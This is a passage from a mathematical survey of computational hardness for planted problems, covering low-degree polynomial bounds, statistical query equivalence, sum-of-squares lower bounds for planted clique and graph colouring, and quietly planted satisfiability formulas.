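Without the degree limit, the same sum is a classical statistical tool. Mao shows that for $k \le (2-\varepsilon)\log_2 n$ even the full sum tends to its constant term, so no test beats guessing in the limit. Between $2\log_2 n$ and $\sqrt n$, the data contain evidence of the clique, but only in high-degree patterns.

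Choi and colleagues study a version with Gaussian noise, where truncation has a simple form. Each pair of vertices has a normally distributed value with variance 1, whose mean is $\mu$ if the pair is in the hidden structure and 0 otherwise. Let $X$ be the number of pairs that two independently drawn hidden structures share. The squared length of the full likelihood ratio is the average of $e^{\mu^2 X}$, and truncating at degree $D$ replaces the exponential with its Taylor series up to the term $(\mu^2X)^D/D!$. Two random cliques rarely overlap much, but the exponential is so large when they do that these overlaps can dominate the full average while hardly affecting the truncated one.

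The method can also predict that there is no gap. In the same Gaussian setting, Choi and colleagues find a gap for hidden cliques and for thick cycles, but none for perfect matchings, spanning trees or stars. In each case the low-degree bound matches the best fast test, up to factors smaller than any power of $n$.

### What degree has to do with running time

A polynomial of degree $D$ in the entries of a graph has at most $n^{O(D)}$ terms, so evaluating it term by term takes time $n^{O(D)}$. Researchers use the converse as a rule of thumb and expect a problem that needs degree $D$ to need time about $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

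Those factors matter at the boundary of polynomial time. Evaluating a polynomial of degree $\log n$ term by term takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is more than polynomial, but many useful polynomials of that degree have a structure that makes them much faster to evaluate. Spectral methods are the main example. To find a matrix's leading eigenvector, power iteration starts with any typical vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix. If the leading eigenvalue is twice the size of the next, each round doubles the leading eigenvector's share relative to the others, and 20 rounds increase it about a millionfold. Each round raises the degree by a constant, so about $\log n$ rounds evaluate a polynomial of degree about $\log n$ in polynomial time.

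In *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, Schramm and Wein (2020) explain why low-degree polynomials can also approximate message passing. Message passing usually runs for a constant number of rounds, and a constant-degree polynomial approximates each round well. If it needs a spectral method to initialize it, the total degree rises to about $\log n$.

In the sharper form of the rule, degree $D$ corresponds to time around $e^D = n^{D/\log n}$, so failure at degrees somewhat above $\log n$, such as $(\log n)^{1.1}$, counts as evidence against all polynomial-time algorithms. The planted clique problem fits this correspondence. For $k = n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, the sum becomes large at degrees of order $(\log n)^2$, and exhaustive search takes roughly $e^{(\log n)^2} = n^{\log n}$ time.

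Low-degree polynomials don't seem to capture some simple algorithms. In a null graph, a greedy algorithm that keeps adding any vertex adjacent to all of its current clique reaches a size of about $\log_2 n$, half the maximum. Nobody knows how to imitate it with a low-degree polynomial, and according to the American Institute of Mathematics report, it is possible, even likely, that some such algorithms have no low-degree imitation. The workshop's participants tried to prove this for cliques of size $0.9\log_2 n$, but succeeded only for polynomials of constant degree that treat all vertices alike. Low-degree bounds are thus weaker evidence of hardness for optimisation problems on pure noise than for planted problems.

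### Recovery needs its own measure

The low-degree advantage measures detection, and it can be huge where recovery still seems hard. Schramm and Wein study this situation in a matrix version of the party where the host only raises the chance of friendship. The data are an $n \times n$ symmetric table $Y$ of standard normal noise, with $\lambda$ added wherever the row and the column both belong to a hidden group. Each index joins the group with probability $\rho$. Let $v_1$ be 1 if the first index belongs to the group and 0 if not. The measure for recovery is the smallest mean squared error of any polynomial estimate of $v_1$:

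$$\mathrm{MMSE}_{D} = \min_{\deg f\le D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}\big[(f(Y)-v_1)^2\big].$$

Ignoring the data and answering $\rho$ gives an error of $\rho - \rho^2$. Schramm and Wein set $\lambda = n^{-a}$ and $\rho = n^{-b}$ with $0 < b < 1/2$. They prove that if $a > 1/2-b$, even polynomials of degree $n^{\epsilon}$, for some small constant $\epsilon$, do essentially no better than this constant estimate. If $a < 1/2-b$, some polynomial of constant degree recovers the group almost perfectly.

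With a million indices and a group of about 32,000, the thresholds are about 0.03 for recovery and 0.001 for detection, about the same as for the dense group at the party. Using a null distribution with the same mean and covariance as the planted one raises the detection threshold to about 0.01, which closes only part of the gap between detection and recovery.

Hopkins and Steurer had earlier measured recovery by dividing a polynomial's correlation with $v_1$ by its typical size on *null* data. Schramm and Wein show that a polynomial can score well on this measure just by taking larger values on planted data, so the measure follows the detection threshold. Dividing by the polynomial's size on planted data avoids this problem but makes the calculation harder than the one for detection, because the entries of planted data are not independent and the basis polynomials that were orthogonal on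 null data no longer are.

*Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* gets around this difficulty by showing that a fast recovery algorithm would give a fast test with almost no false alarms. The test adds fresh noise to one copy of the data and subtracts it from another, in amounts chosen so that the noise in the two copies is independent. It then runs the recovery algorithm on the first copy and compares the output with the second. If the data are planted, the two match well with at least some constant probability. If the data are null, the second copy is noise unrelated to the output, so a good match is exponentially unlikely.

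A mild bound on the advantage is enough to rule out such a test. If one planted table is hidden among $M$ null ones, a test whose false-alarm rate is far below $1/M$ will still detect it. But $\mathrm{Adv}_D^2 - 1$ is $M$ times smaller for this new problem than for the original, so even a fairly large original advantage becomes negligible. Assuming that no fast test works when the advantage is negligible, recovery in the region $a > 1/2-b$ takes time at least $\exp(n^{2a-o(1)})$, which is about what the best known algorithms need wherever recovery is possible. Unlike Schramm and Wein's theorem, which is unconditional but covers only polynomials, this lower bound applies to every algorithm if the assumption, which is unproved, holds.

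### Statistical queries

An older restricted class limits how an algorithm may use its data. In the *statistical query* model, which Michael Kearns introduced for designing noise-tolerant learning algorithms, an algorithm never sees individual samples. It submits a function $\phi$ with values between 0 and 1 and asks for its average $p$ over the data distribution. An adversary may shift the answer by up to

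$$\max\left(\frac1N,\ \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}\right),$$

which is roughly the error of an average over $N$ real samples. The source of these answers is called VSTAT($N$), and the algorithm's cost is the number of queries it makes. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, note that the model can implement local search, simulated annealing, methods based on moments and the standard iterative methods of convex optimisation.

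The model does not count the computation needed to evaluate $\phi$, so it can miss computational hardness when the data consist of one large object. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* that if a whole graph counts as one sample, the single query "does it contain a $k$-clique?" solves planted clique with VSTAT(4).

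Feldman and colleagues therefore used a bipartite version with many small samples. Each sample is a row of $n$ bits. With probability $k/n$, the row has 1s in the same $k$ hidden positions and random bits elsewhere. Otherwise, all its bits are random. Stacking $n$ rows gives a table with a hidden block of 1s, about $k$ by $k$. For $k \le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives a lower bound of $n^{\Omega(\log r)}$ queries to VSTAT($n^2/(rk^2)$) for any algorithm in the model. Setting $r = n/k^2$ gives VSTAT($n$), which matches the precision available from the table's $n$ samples. At $k = n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, the bound becomes $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ queries, which grows faster than any polynomial.

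Such proofs rely on the *statistical dimension*, which measures how strongly two planted distributions with different hidden positions resemble each other, relative to the null. If nearly all pairs are almost unrelated, each query can give information about only a small fraction of the possible positions, so the algorithm needs many queries.

Brennan and colleagues proved that this approach and the low-degree approach are nearly equivalent. If an algorithm solves a detection problem with far fewer than $2^{d/2}$ queries to VSTAT($N/3$), then some polynomial of degree at most $d^2$, given $4dN$ samples, has planted and null averages that differ by more than one null standard deviation. When the entries of each sample are independent, a degree of order $d$ is enough. Conversely, if a polynomial of degree $d$ achieves this separation with $N$ samples, the statistical dimension is at most $2^{O(d)}$,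 so the statistical dimension cannot give a lower bound of more than $2^{O(d)}$ queries.

The theorem requires that no high-degree function of a few samples can distinguish the distributions. The one-query solution to planted clique violates this condition. In problems with many samples, adding a little noise is usually enough to satisfy it. Brennan and colleagues extend the comparison to planted clique by converting the single graph into many noisier samples.

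They remark that it looks like a miracle that so many restricted models give the same thresholds, including $\sqrt n$ for the planted clique. Their theorem makes part of that agreement less surprising, and it means that low-degree and statistical query bounds for the same problem should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Neither class of algorithms includes algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination.

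### From polynomials to all fast algorithms

The low-degree method grew out of *pseudo-calibration*, a technique for proving that sum-of-squares programs fail on planted clique. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) presents it as a general way to predict how much computing time a detection problem requires. By then the method had reproduced the conjectured thresholds for planted clique, community detection, and sparse and tensor principal component analysis.

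Samuel Hopkins turned this record into a conjecture in a 2018 doctoral thesis, *Statistical Inference and the Sum of Squares Method*. The data consist of one entry for every pair of $n$ vertices, or for every triple or larger set of some fixed size. The conjecture has four conditions:

- Under the null distribution, the entries are independent.
- Relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
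- The low-degree advantage stays bounded at some degree $D \ge (\log n)^{1+c}$, for a constant $c > 0$.
- Noise then replaces each entry of the planted data, independently with some fixed probability $\delta > 0$, by a fresh draw from the null distribution.

The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm then achieves strong detection, however small $\delta$ is.

The noise is meant to defeat algebraic methods, which can solve a large system of exact equations but fail when a small fraction of the equations are wrong. The vertices of a planted clique remain almost completely connected to one another after the noise is added. The symmetry condition excludes contrived problems in which particular positions play special roles.

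Counterexamples have since refuted the conjecture in this form, so Choi and colleagues assume it only for the family of problems they study and call it a "working hypothesis".

For some very symmetric problems, a small advantage provably rules out detection. Participants in the American Institute of Mathematics workshop considered noisy strings of $n$ bits whose planted distribution does not change under any reordering of the bits. If the excess of the advantage over 1 tends to zero at degree $C\log n$, for a large enough constant $C$, then no test can detect the planting, whatever its running time. A graph has far less symmetry, since relabelling its vertices moves the entries only in certain combinations. The standard bounds also do not rule out every way a polynomial could succeed. They exclude polynomials whose averages under the planted and null distributions are far apart relative to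 their spread, but a polynomial without that separation might still fall on the right side of a cutoff most of the time.

Wein's 2025 survey measures the complexity of a statistical task by the lowest degree at which a polynomial can solve it. A lower bound on this degree is a theorem about a large class of algorithms, whether or not any version of the low-degree conjecture is true. For noisy problems that resemble those where the method has succeeded, the bound is also evidence that no fast algorithm exists, or at least that any fast algorithm would have to work differently from spectral methods and message passing.

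## Sum-of-squares proofs and what they cannot certify

A *sum-of-squares* (SoS) program attempts refutation by searching for an algebraic proof that a graph has no clique of size $k$. Wein notes that SoS also works on many problems with partly adversarial data, where low-degree polynomials seem less useful. Researchers therefore tend to regard SoS as the stronger method and its failures as stronger evidence of hardness.

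### A proof made of squares

Take any clique at the party, and let $x_i$ be 1 if guest $i$ belongs to it and 0 otherwise, so that $x_i^2 = x_i$. If guests 1 and 2 are strangers, they can't both belong, so $x_1x_2 = 0$. Expanding a square with these two rules gives

$$1 - x_1 - x_2 = (1 - x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

A square is never negative, so $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. This fact is trivial, but other SoS proofs have the same form. Each expresses the difference between a bound and the quantity it limits as a sum of squares, which anyone can check by multiplying out.

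Now suppose five guests sit in a ring and each is friends only with the two beside them. The largest clique has two members, and this identity proves it:

$$2 - \sum_{i=1}^5 x_i = \big[x_1(1-x_2-x_5)\big]^2 + \big[(1-x_1)(1-x_2-x_4)\big]^2 + \big[(1-x_1)(1-x_3-x_5)\big]^2 .$$

The first square covers cliques that contain guest 1, and the other two cover cliques that don't. Each square has degree 4 before simplification. With squares of degree 2, the best provable bound for the ring is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$.

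### The hierarchy

For even $d$, the degree-$d$ SoS program takes the graph, the equations that a clique must satisfy, and the quantity to bound, here the sum of the $x_i$. It searches all proofs whose terms have degree at most $d$ and returns the best bound they prove. For the ring it returns 2.236 at degree 2 and 2 at degree 4. The bound is always valid, so the program becomes a refuter if it outputs NO whenever the bound is below $k$.

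The search is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has a row for each product of up to $d/2$ variables, about $n^{d/2}$ in total. The running time is $n^{O(d)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed $d$, but for a graph with a million vertices the degree-4 matrix has half a trillion rows.

The degree-2 program is equivalent to the *Lovász theta function*, introduced in 1979. For decades its value on a null graph was known only up to a constant factor, most recently to lie between $\sqrt n$ and $2\sqrt n$. Potechin and Xu (2026) proved in *Sharp Lovász-Theta Bounds on Random Graphs* that it is $(1+o(1))\sqrt n$. So on a million vertices, degree 2 rules out cliques much larger than about 1,000, whereas counting edges rules out only those with more than 71% of the vertices. The largest clique in such a graph has about 33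 vertices, so higher degrees could still prove a much smaller bound.

### Averages with no distribution behind them

Showing that the program fails means showing that no proof of degree $d$ exists, and there are infinitely many candidates. A single object can exclude them all. If there were a real probability distribution over cliques of size $k$ in the graph, every polynomial in the $x_i$ would have an average. A degree-$d$ *pseudo-expectation*, written $\tilde{\mathbb E}$, assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most $d$ as if it were such an average. It has to pass these checks:

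- The assignment is linear, and $\tilde{\mathbb E}[1] = 1$.
- Replacing $x_i^2$ by $x_i$ changes nothing, and every product that includes two non-adjacent vertices has average 0.
- The average of $\sum_i x_i$ is $k$.
- The average of $p^2$ is at least 0 for every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $d/2$.

The numbers need not come from a real distribution. For the ring of five, the averages can be 0.447 for each guest, 0.276 for each pair of friends and 0 for each pair of strangers. These numbers pass every degree-2 check, yet they give an average clique size of 2.236 in a network where no clique has more than two members.

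Now suppose a degree-$d$ proof showed that the clique size is at most some $b < k$. Applying $\tilde{\mathbb E}$ to both sides would give $b-k$ on the left, which is negative, and an average of squares on the right, which is nonnegative. So no such proof can exist. Whenever no refutation exists, a pseudo-expectation does, so this method can always show that there is no refutation. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) reviews this duality.

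For a null graph at degree 2, a simple choice is to give each vertex the average $k/n$, each adjacent pair $2(k/n)^2$ and each non-adjacent pair 0. Only the condition on squares takes any work to check. The matrix of signs, $+1$ for edges and $-1$ for non-edges, has eigenvalues down to about $-2\sqrt n$. The diagonal entries $k/n$ outweigh $(k/n)^2$ times the most negative eigenvalue as long as $k$ is below $\sqrt n/2$, which is 500 for a graph with a million vertices. Potechin and Xu's theorem implies that a better choice of values works for $k$ up to 1,000 in the same graph.

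### Copying the averages from the planted distribution

Feige and Krauthgamer extended the simple choice to larger sets. They assigned a set of $a$ vertices the average $2^{a(a-1)/2}(k/n)^a$ if it is a clique and 0 otherwise. These averages work for a weaker hierarchy of programs, but fail for SoS at degree 4 once $k$ exceeds about $n^{1/3}$.

The flaw in Feige and Krauthgamer's numbers is that they give every vertex the same average, however many neighbours it has. Let $g_{ij}$ be the sign of the pair $i,j$, and let $s_i = \sum_j g_{ij}x_j$, the number of clique members adjacent to vertex $i$ minus the number not adjacent to it. In a planted graph, vertex $i$ belongs to the clique with probability $k/n$, and then $s_i$ is about $k$, so $s_i^4$ averages at least about $k^5/n$. Feige and Krauthgamer's numbers give it an average of order $k^2$ on null graphs. With a million vertices, the two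 estimates agree at $k = 100$, but at $k = 500$ the planted one is about 125 times larger, ignoring constants. Jonathan Kelner used this mismatch to construct a polynomial whose square has a negative average, whereas a pseudo-expectation must give every such square a nonnegative average.

Hopkins, Kothari and Potechin repaired the construction at degree 4 by adding a correction for these polynomials. Degree 6 required too many corrections, and each one caused new failures. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Kothari and colleagues, 2016) makes all the corrections at once.

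Their starting point was an observer with limited computing power. Someone with unlimited time who sees a planted graph knows whether vertex 17 is in the clique, so the probability is 0 or 1. An observer who can compute only simple statistics might reasonably say $k/n$, and a little more if vertex 17 has many neighbours. Those estimates are *calibrated* if they have the right average over planted graphs. Barak and colleagues go further and ask for the right average over null graphs, which contain no clique of size $k$ at all:

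$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}\big[\tilde{\mathbb E}_G\, f(G,x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}\big[f(G,x)\big]$$

for every $f$ of low degree in both the graph's signs and the $x_i$. This is pseudo-calibration. If $\tilde{\mathbb E}_G$ itself must also be a low-degree function of the graph, the condition leaves no freedom. Writing $x_S$ for the product of the $x_i$ in a vertex set $S$, $\chi_T$ for the product of the signs in a set $T$ of pairs, and $V(T)$ for the vertices that $T$ touches, the solution is

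$$\tilde{\mathbb E}_G[x_S] = \sum_{T:\,|V(T)\cup S|\le\tau} \left(\frac kn\right)^{|V(T)\cup S|}\chi_T(G).$$

Each coefficient is the probability that a planted clique contains all the vertices in $S$ and $T$. The cutoff $\tau$ limits the size of the patterns.

For a single vertex $i$, the first term is $k/n$. The terms for single edges at $i$ add $(k/n)^2$ times the number of neighbours minus the number of non-neighbours. With a million vertices and $k = 200$, a vertex whose degree is one standard deviation above the mean has 1,000 more neighbours than non-neighbours. This raises its average from 0.0002 to 0.00024, about what Bayes' rule would give for that degree.

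The formula also assigns exactly 0 to any set $S$ that is not a clique. If $i$ and $j$ in $S$ are not adjacent, we can pair each pattern $T$ that lacks $ij$ with the pattern formed by adding $ij$ to $T$. The two terms have the same coefficient, because $i$ and $j$ are already counted as members of $S$, but opposite signs, so they cancel.

Most of the paper is about the remaining check, that squares have non-negative averages. This means showing that a large matrix of fake averages has no negative eigenvalues, even though its entries all depend on the same edges. Barak and colleagues split it into *graph matrices*, one for each small pattern that links a row's vertices to a column's. The norm of a graph matrix depends mainly on the smallest number of vertices whose deletion disconnects the two ends of its pattern. Cutting every pattern at such a set of vertices gives an approximate factorisation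 $LQL^{\top}$, which has no negative eigenvalues if $Q$ has none. But the pieces on either side of a cut can share vertices, which creates errors too large to ignore, so the proof factors the errors in the same way and repeats this about $2d$ times.

### Just short of the square root

The theorem is that, for some constant $c$, the degree-$d$ program almost certainly fails to rule out cliques of size

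$$n^{1/2 - c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$$

in a null graph. For any fixed $d$ the exponent tends to $1/2$. To rule out cliques of size $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the degree has to grow in proportion to $\log n$, and the program then takes $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ time, much like exhaustive search.

The shortfall comes from the cutoff $\tau$. If $k = n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, leaving out the larger patterns causes errors that shrink roughly like $n^{-\varepsilon\tau}$. These errors must be smaller than the smallest eigenvalues they could affect. Those eigenvalues are a power of $n$ that gets smaller as $d$ grows, so $\tau$ must be at least a multiple of $d/\varepsilon$. But, as in the low-degree calculation, the number of patterns on $\tau$ vertices outweighs the factor $n^{-\varepsilon\tau}$ unless $\tau$ is below a multiple of $\varepsilon\log n$. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon$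 is at least a multiple of $\sqrt{d/\log n}$.

This loss is smaller than any fixed power of $n$ but larger than any power of $\log n$. As Kunisky and Mao point out, the bound therefore doesn't cover part of the range below $\sqrt n$, such as cliques of size $\sqrt n/\log n$. It is also weak for graphs of realistic size. With a million vertices, $d = 4$, logarithms to base 2 and $c = 1$ (the paper doesn't compute $c$), the formula gives a clique of two vertices.

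*Sharp Norms from Finite Structure* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap at degree 4 by constructing pseudo-expectations that satisfy all the constraints for every $k$ from 9 up to a constant multiple of $\sqrt n$. Hopkins, Kothari and Potechin's earlier degree-4 construction had lost logarithmic factors, partly because the available estimates for graph matrices were only accurate up to such factors. Some graph matrices do have a logarithmic factor in their norm. The matrix of signs has norm of order $\sqrt n$, but the diagonal matrix of its row sums has norm equal to the largest row sum in absolute value, which is of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$. With a million vertices, the two norms are about 2,000 and 5,000.

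*Randomstrasse101* (2026), a collection of open problems, listed finding sharp bounds for graph matrices. Xu and colleagues give a rule that determines the powers of $n$ and $\log n$ for every fixed pattern. However, their clique theorem covers only degree 4, and Kunisky and Mao still cite the 2016 bound as the best known for general degrees.

### From refutation to detection

Barak and colleagues' theorem shows that SoS cannot certify the absence of a clique in null graphs, which does not by itself make a planted clique hard to detect. The theorem rules out the obvious SoS test, which outputs "planted" when the program's value is high, because the value is also high on null graphs. It also undermines some ways of using SoS for recovery, because in a planted graph the program has a solution of value $k$ that is built only from the random part of the graph and contains no information about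 the clique's members.

Wein points out that SoS underperforms on some detection problems because it is designed for certification, a harder task than these problems require. A modified version, the *local statistics hierarchy*, targets detection directly. For planted clique, the detection and certification thresholds coincide.

The proof contains a bound for detection even though the theorem doesn't. Setting $S$ to the empty set in the formula for $\tilde{\mathbb E}_G[x_S]$ gives

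$$\tilde{\mathbb E}_G[1] = \sum_{T:\,|V(T)|\le\tau}\left(\frac kn\right)^{|V(T)|}\chi_T(G),$$

which is the likelihood ratio with the larger patterns removed. It has to be close to 1 on almost all null graphs, and its variance there is the squared low-degree advantage minus 1, with a limit on vertices instead of edges. Proving that the advantage is close to 1 is therefore the first step of the SoS proof, and usually a much easier one than the check on squares.

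Hopkins, Raghavendra and colleagues (2017), in *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures*, connected sum-of-squares proofs to eigenvalues for a wide class of problems. They proved that if the degree-$d$ program refutes null instances, then there is a matrix whose entries are polynomials of degree $O(d)$ in the data and whose largest eigenvalue averages at most 1 on null data and at least $n^{10d}$ on planted data. For these problems, computing one eigenvalue is therefore about as good as solving a huge semidefinite program.

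The result requires the planted solution to survive heavy noise. A clique of $n^{\varepsilon+0.01}$ vertices does, for example. If we keep only the edges among $n^{0.99}$ random vertices and resample all other pairs, about $n^{\varepsilon}$ of the clique's vertices still form a clique.

Hopkins and colleagues conjectured that a single polynomial of degree $O(d\log n)$ could replace the matrix. SoS would then fail wherever low-degree polynomials fail, and researchers could predict its limits with routine algebra. The theorem about matrices doesn't prove this, because the largest positive eigenvalue of a matrix need not be close to any low-degree polynomial. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue largest in absolute value, so if planting creates an eigenvalue of 10 but the noise has one of $-1{,}000$, it finds the one from the noise.

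Hopkins and colleagues confirmed the prediction for sparse and tensor principal component analysis by proving the sum-of-squares bounds directly. Wein's 2025 survey still lists the general statement as a conjecture.

### Colouring a random graph

Nobody has a general argument for deriving a low-degree bound from an SoS bound either, and this matters for colouring. The vertices of each colour form an *independent set*, meaning that no edges join them. In a null graph on a million vertices, these sets have at most about 33 members, so the graph needs at least 30,000 colours.

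A fast refuter can rule out only colourings with far fewer colours. The degree-2 program excludes colourings with far fewer than $\sqrt n$ colours, because some colour would have far more than $\sqrt n$ vertices, and the program excludes independent sets that large. Kothari and Manohar (2021), in *A Stress-Free Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for Coloring*, proved that degrees up to order $\varepsilon^2\log n$ fail to rule out colourings with $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ colours, so raising the degree that far hardly helps. Their short proof converts pseudo-expectations for large independent sets into pseudo-expectations for colourings, which avoids new estimates for random matrices. In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Coloring Random Graphs* (2025), Aaron Potechin and Jeff Xu closed the remaining gap for constant degrees. According to the American Institute of Mathematics workshop report, constant-degree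 programs fail from about $\sqrt n$ colours upwards, which is 1,000 in the example.

The low-degree bound is weaker here. It starts at $n^{2/3}$ colours, or 10,000 when $n = 10^6$, and relies on a planted distribution from *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (2023). Each vertex gets two random labels. Vertices with the same first label are never adjacent, so the first labels form a colouring. Vertices that share only the second label are always adjacent, which makes up for the missing edges. Every other pair is adjacent with probability $1/2$.

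The workshop's participants tried to extend the bound to fewer colours and found an obstacle. In any planted distribution that assigns labels independently and lets the labels determine the colours and edge probabilities, the signed count of 4-cycles averages at least about $n^4$ divided by the cube of the number of colours. Its standard deviation on null graphs is about $n^2$, so below $n^{2/3}$ colours this polynomial alone detects the planting. A different kind of planted distribution might avoid this obstacle. A low-degree polynomial might also be able to refute colourings that constant-degree SoS cannot, though the participants would find that extremely surprising.

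Each of these SoS bounds applies to a particular way of writing the problem as equations, and Wein warns that other natural formulations may be more powerful.

### Sparse graphs and sharp constants

The graphs so far have about half of all possible edges. In sparser graphs, where the average degree is a constant $\Delta$, a few vertices with unusually many neighbours make the standard matrix estimates fail. Kothari, Potechin and Xu (2024) proved the first SoS lower bound above degree 4 for any problem on such graphs, in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Independent Set on Ultra-Sparse Random Graphs*. The degree-2 program bounds the size of independent sets by a constant times $n/\sqrt\Delta$, and raising the degree to $2t$ improves this bound by a factor of at most order $t^4$.

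Potechin and Xu's 2026 theorem on the degree-2 program gives the exact constant, which pseudo-calibration could not supply because it offers no candidate there. They built their averages step by step from graph matrices that behave like independent random matrices, even though they all depend on the same edges. With collaborators, they then used the same approach on *ellipsoid fitting*, the problem of finding how many random points an ellipsoid centred at the origin can pass through. In high dimensions, the threshold is a quarter of the dimension squared. Two other groups independently reached similar results.

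A lower bound against SoS does not rule out faster algorithms of other kinds. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) proves that SoS needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ time to refute certain random systems of linear equations, and gives a different algorithm that refutes them in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time.

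## Planting a satisfying assignment so that it cannot be detected

A planted solution to a logical formula is harder to hide than a planted clique, because it affects every condition in the formula, while the clique affects only the pairs among its own members. The standard example is *satisfiability* (SAT), a constraint satisfaction problem in which each of $n$ variables is true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of $q$ literals, at least one of which must be true. In 3-SAT, where $q = 3$, the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_5$" rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables.

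A null formula consists of $m$ clauses on variables chosen at random from $n$, each negated with probability 1/2. For 3-SAT, such a formula almost always has a solution if $m/n$ is below about 4.27 and almost never has one above that. Formulas near this density are the hardest for many solvers, but some practical solvers cannot prove that a formula has no solution. When one of them fails on a null formula, it may be because no solution exists. Planting guarantees a solution, but it is useful here only if it doesn't also make the formula easy.

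### Seven patterns and a majority vote

The simple recipe is to pick a random assignment, draw clauses from the null distribution and keep only those that the assignment satisfies. Any three variables can be negated in eight ways, one of which makes all three literals false and is therefore excluded. The other seven remain equally likely. Three of them have one true literal, three have two and one has three, so $3 + 6 + 3 = 12$ of their 21 literals are true. A literal in the formula therefore agrees with the hidden assignment with probability $4/7$.

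A solver can exploit this without knowing the assignment by counting how often each variable appears with and without a negation, then choosing the value that makes most of those literals true. With five clauses per variable, each variable appears about 15 times, and this choice matches the planted assignment for about 71% of the variables. With 100 clauses per variable, it matches for more than 99%.

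The same bias guides local search. The WalkSAT algorithm repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues (2002) found in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* that WalkSAT solves these formulas in about $n^{1.58}$ flips even at the density where it is slowest, but takes exponential time on null formulas near the threshold.

### Balancing the patterns

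Barthel and colleagues treated the frequencies of the seven patterns as adjustable. One repair excludes clauses whose literals are all true under the hidden assignment. The remaining six patterns contain 9 true literals out of 18, so a majority vote gives no information. But two literals of the same clause are both true in one of the six patterns and both false in another, so they agree a third of the time instead of half. Once WalkSAT has set a few variables to match the hidden assignment, these correlations bias neighbouring variables toward it too. WalkSAT's running time peaks at about $n^{2.3}$, which is slower than before but still polynomial.

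A stricter repair keeps only the three patterns with one true literal and the one pattern with three, so the number of true literals is always odd. Each literal is then true half the time, and each pair agrees half the time, so only the three literals together carry information. WalkSAT takes exponential time on these formulas. But anyone who knows that the number of true literals is odd can rewrite each clause as a linear equation modulo 2, called a *3-XOR* constraint, and solve the system by Gaussian elimination.

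Mixtures of the two repairs avoid the linear equations but keep a weaker pair correlation. If a fraction $p$ of the clauses are all true, with $p$ between 0 and $1/4$, the other patterns can be adjusted so that single literals stay balanced. Two literals of a clause then agree with probability $1/3 + 2p/3$. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, calculated when message passing can pick up such a correlation. Let $\rho$ be twice the probability of agreement minus 1. A variable has about $q(q-1)m/n$ neighbours, and a hint about one variable becomes weaker by a factor $\rho$ when it passes to the next. The hints outgrow the noise if

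$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{1}{q(q-1)\rho^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to 3-SAT.

| Share of all-true clauses | Two literals agree | Clauses per variable needed by message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| 7.3% | 38.2% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 40.0% | 4.2 |
| 15% | 43.3% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 46.7% | 37.5 |
| 25% (3-XOR) | 50.0% | no fixed number is enough |

Barthel and colleagues had estimated that formulas with more than 4.25 clauses per variable are hard when $p$ is between 7.7% and 25%, and they conjectured that the hardest have $p$ just below 25%. The later formula raises the lower limit to about 10%, because message passing already works at 4.25 clauses per variable when $p$ is smaller.

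### The smallest correlated group of literals

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, turned these repairs into a general rule. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the $i$-th literal of a clause is true under the hidden assignment and $-1$ if it is false. The *distribution complexity* $r$ of a recipe is the size of the smallest non-empty set $S$ of positions for which

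$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i\in S} y_i\Big] \neq 0.$$

The simple recipe has $r = 1$, excluding all-true clauses gives $r = 2$, and 3-XOR has $r = 3$. Known algorithms, other than algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination, need $n^{r/2}$ clauses to find the assignment, up to logarithmic factors and regardless of clause length. When $r = 1$, full recovery instead needs about $n\log n$ clauses, because every variable must appear at least once.

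The exponent is easiest to understand for $r = 4$. Each clause gives a slightly informative value for a product of four variables, which links one pair of variables to another pair. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and an eigenvector method can work out their products once each pair appears in about $\log n$ clauses, which requires on the order of $n^2\log n$ clauses in total. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014), by the same three researchers, gives an algorithm of this kind for every $r$.

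With 10,000 variables, about 100,000 clauses make the planted assignment the only solution. But the known methods need a million clauses if $r = 3$ and 100 million if $r = 4$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Feldman and colleagues also proved a lower bound for statistical query algorithms. With the usual VSTAT oracle, which returns one approximate average per query, these algorithms need answers as precise as averages over about $n^r$ clauses. The eigenvector method uses only about the square root of that many clauses, so VSTAT is too weak to represent it. The researchers therefore allowed queries that sort each clause into one of many categories. With about $n^{r/2}$ categories, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

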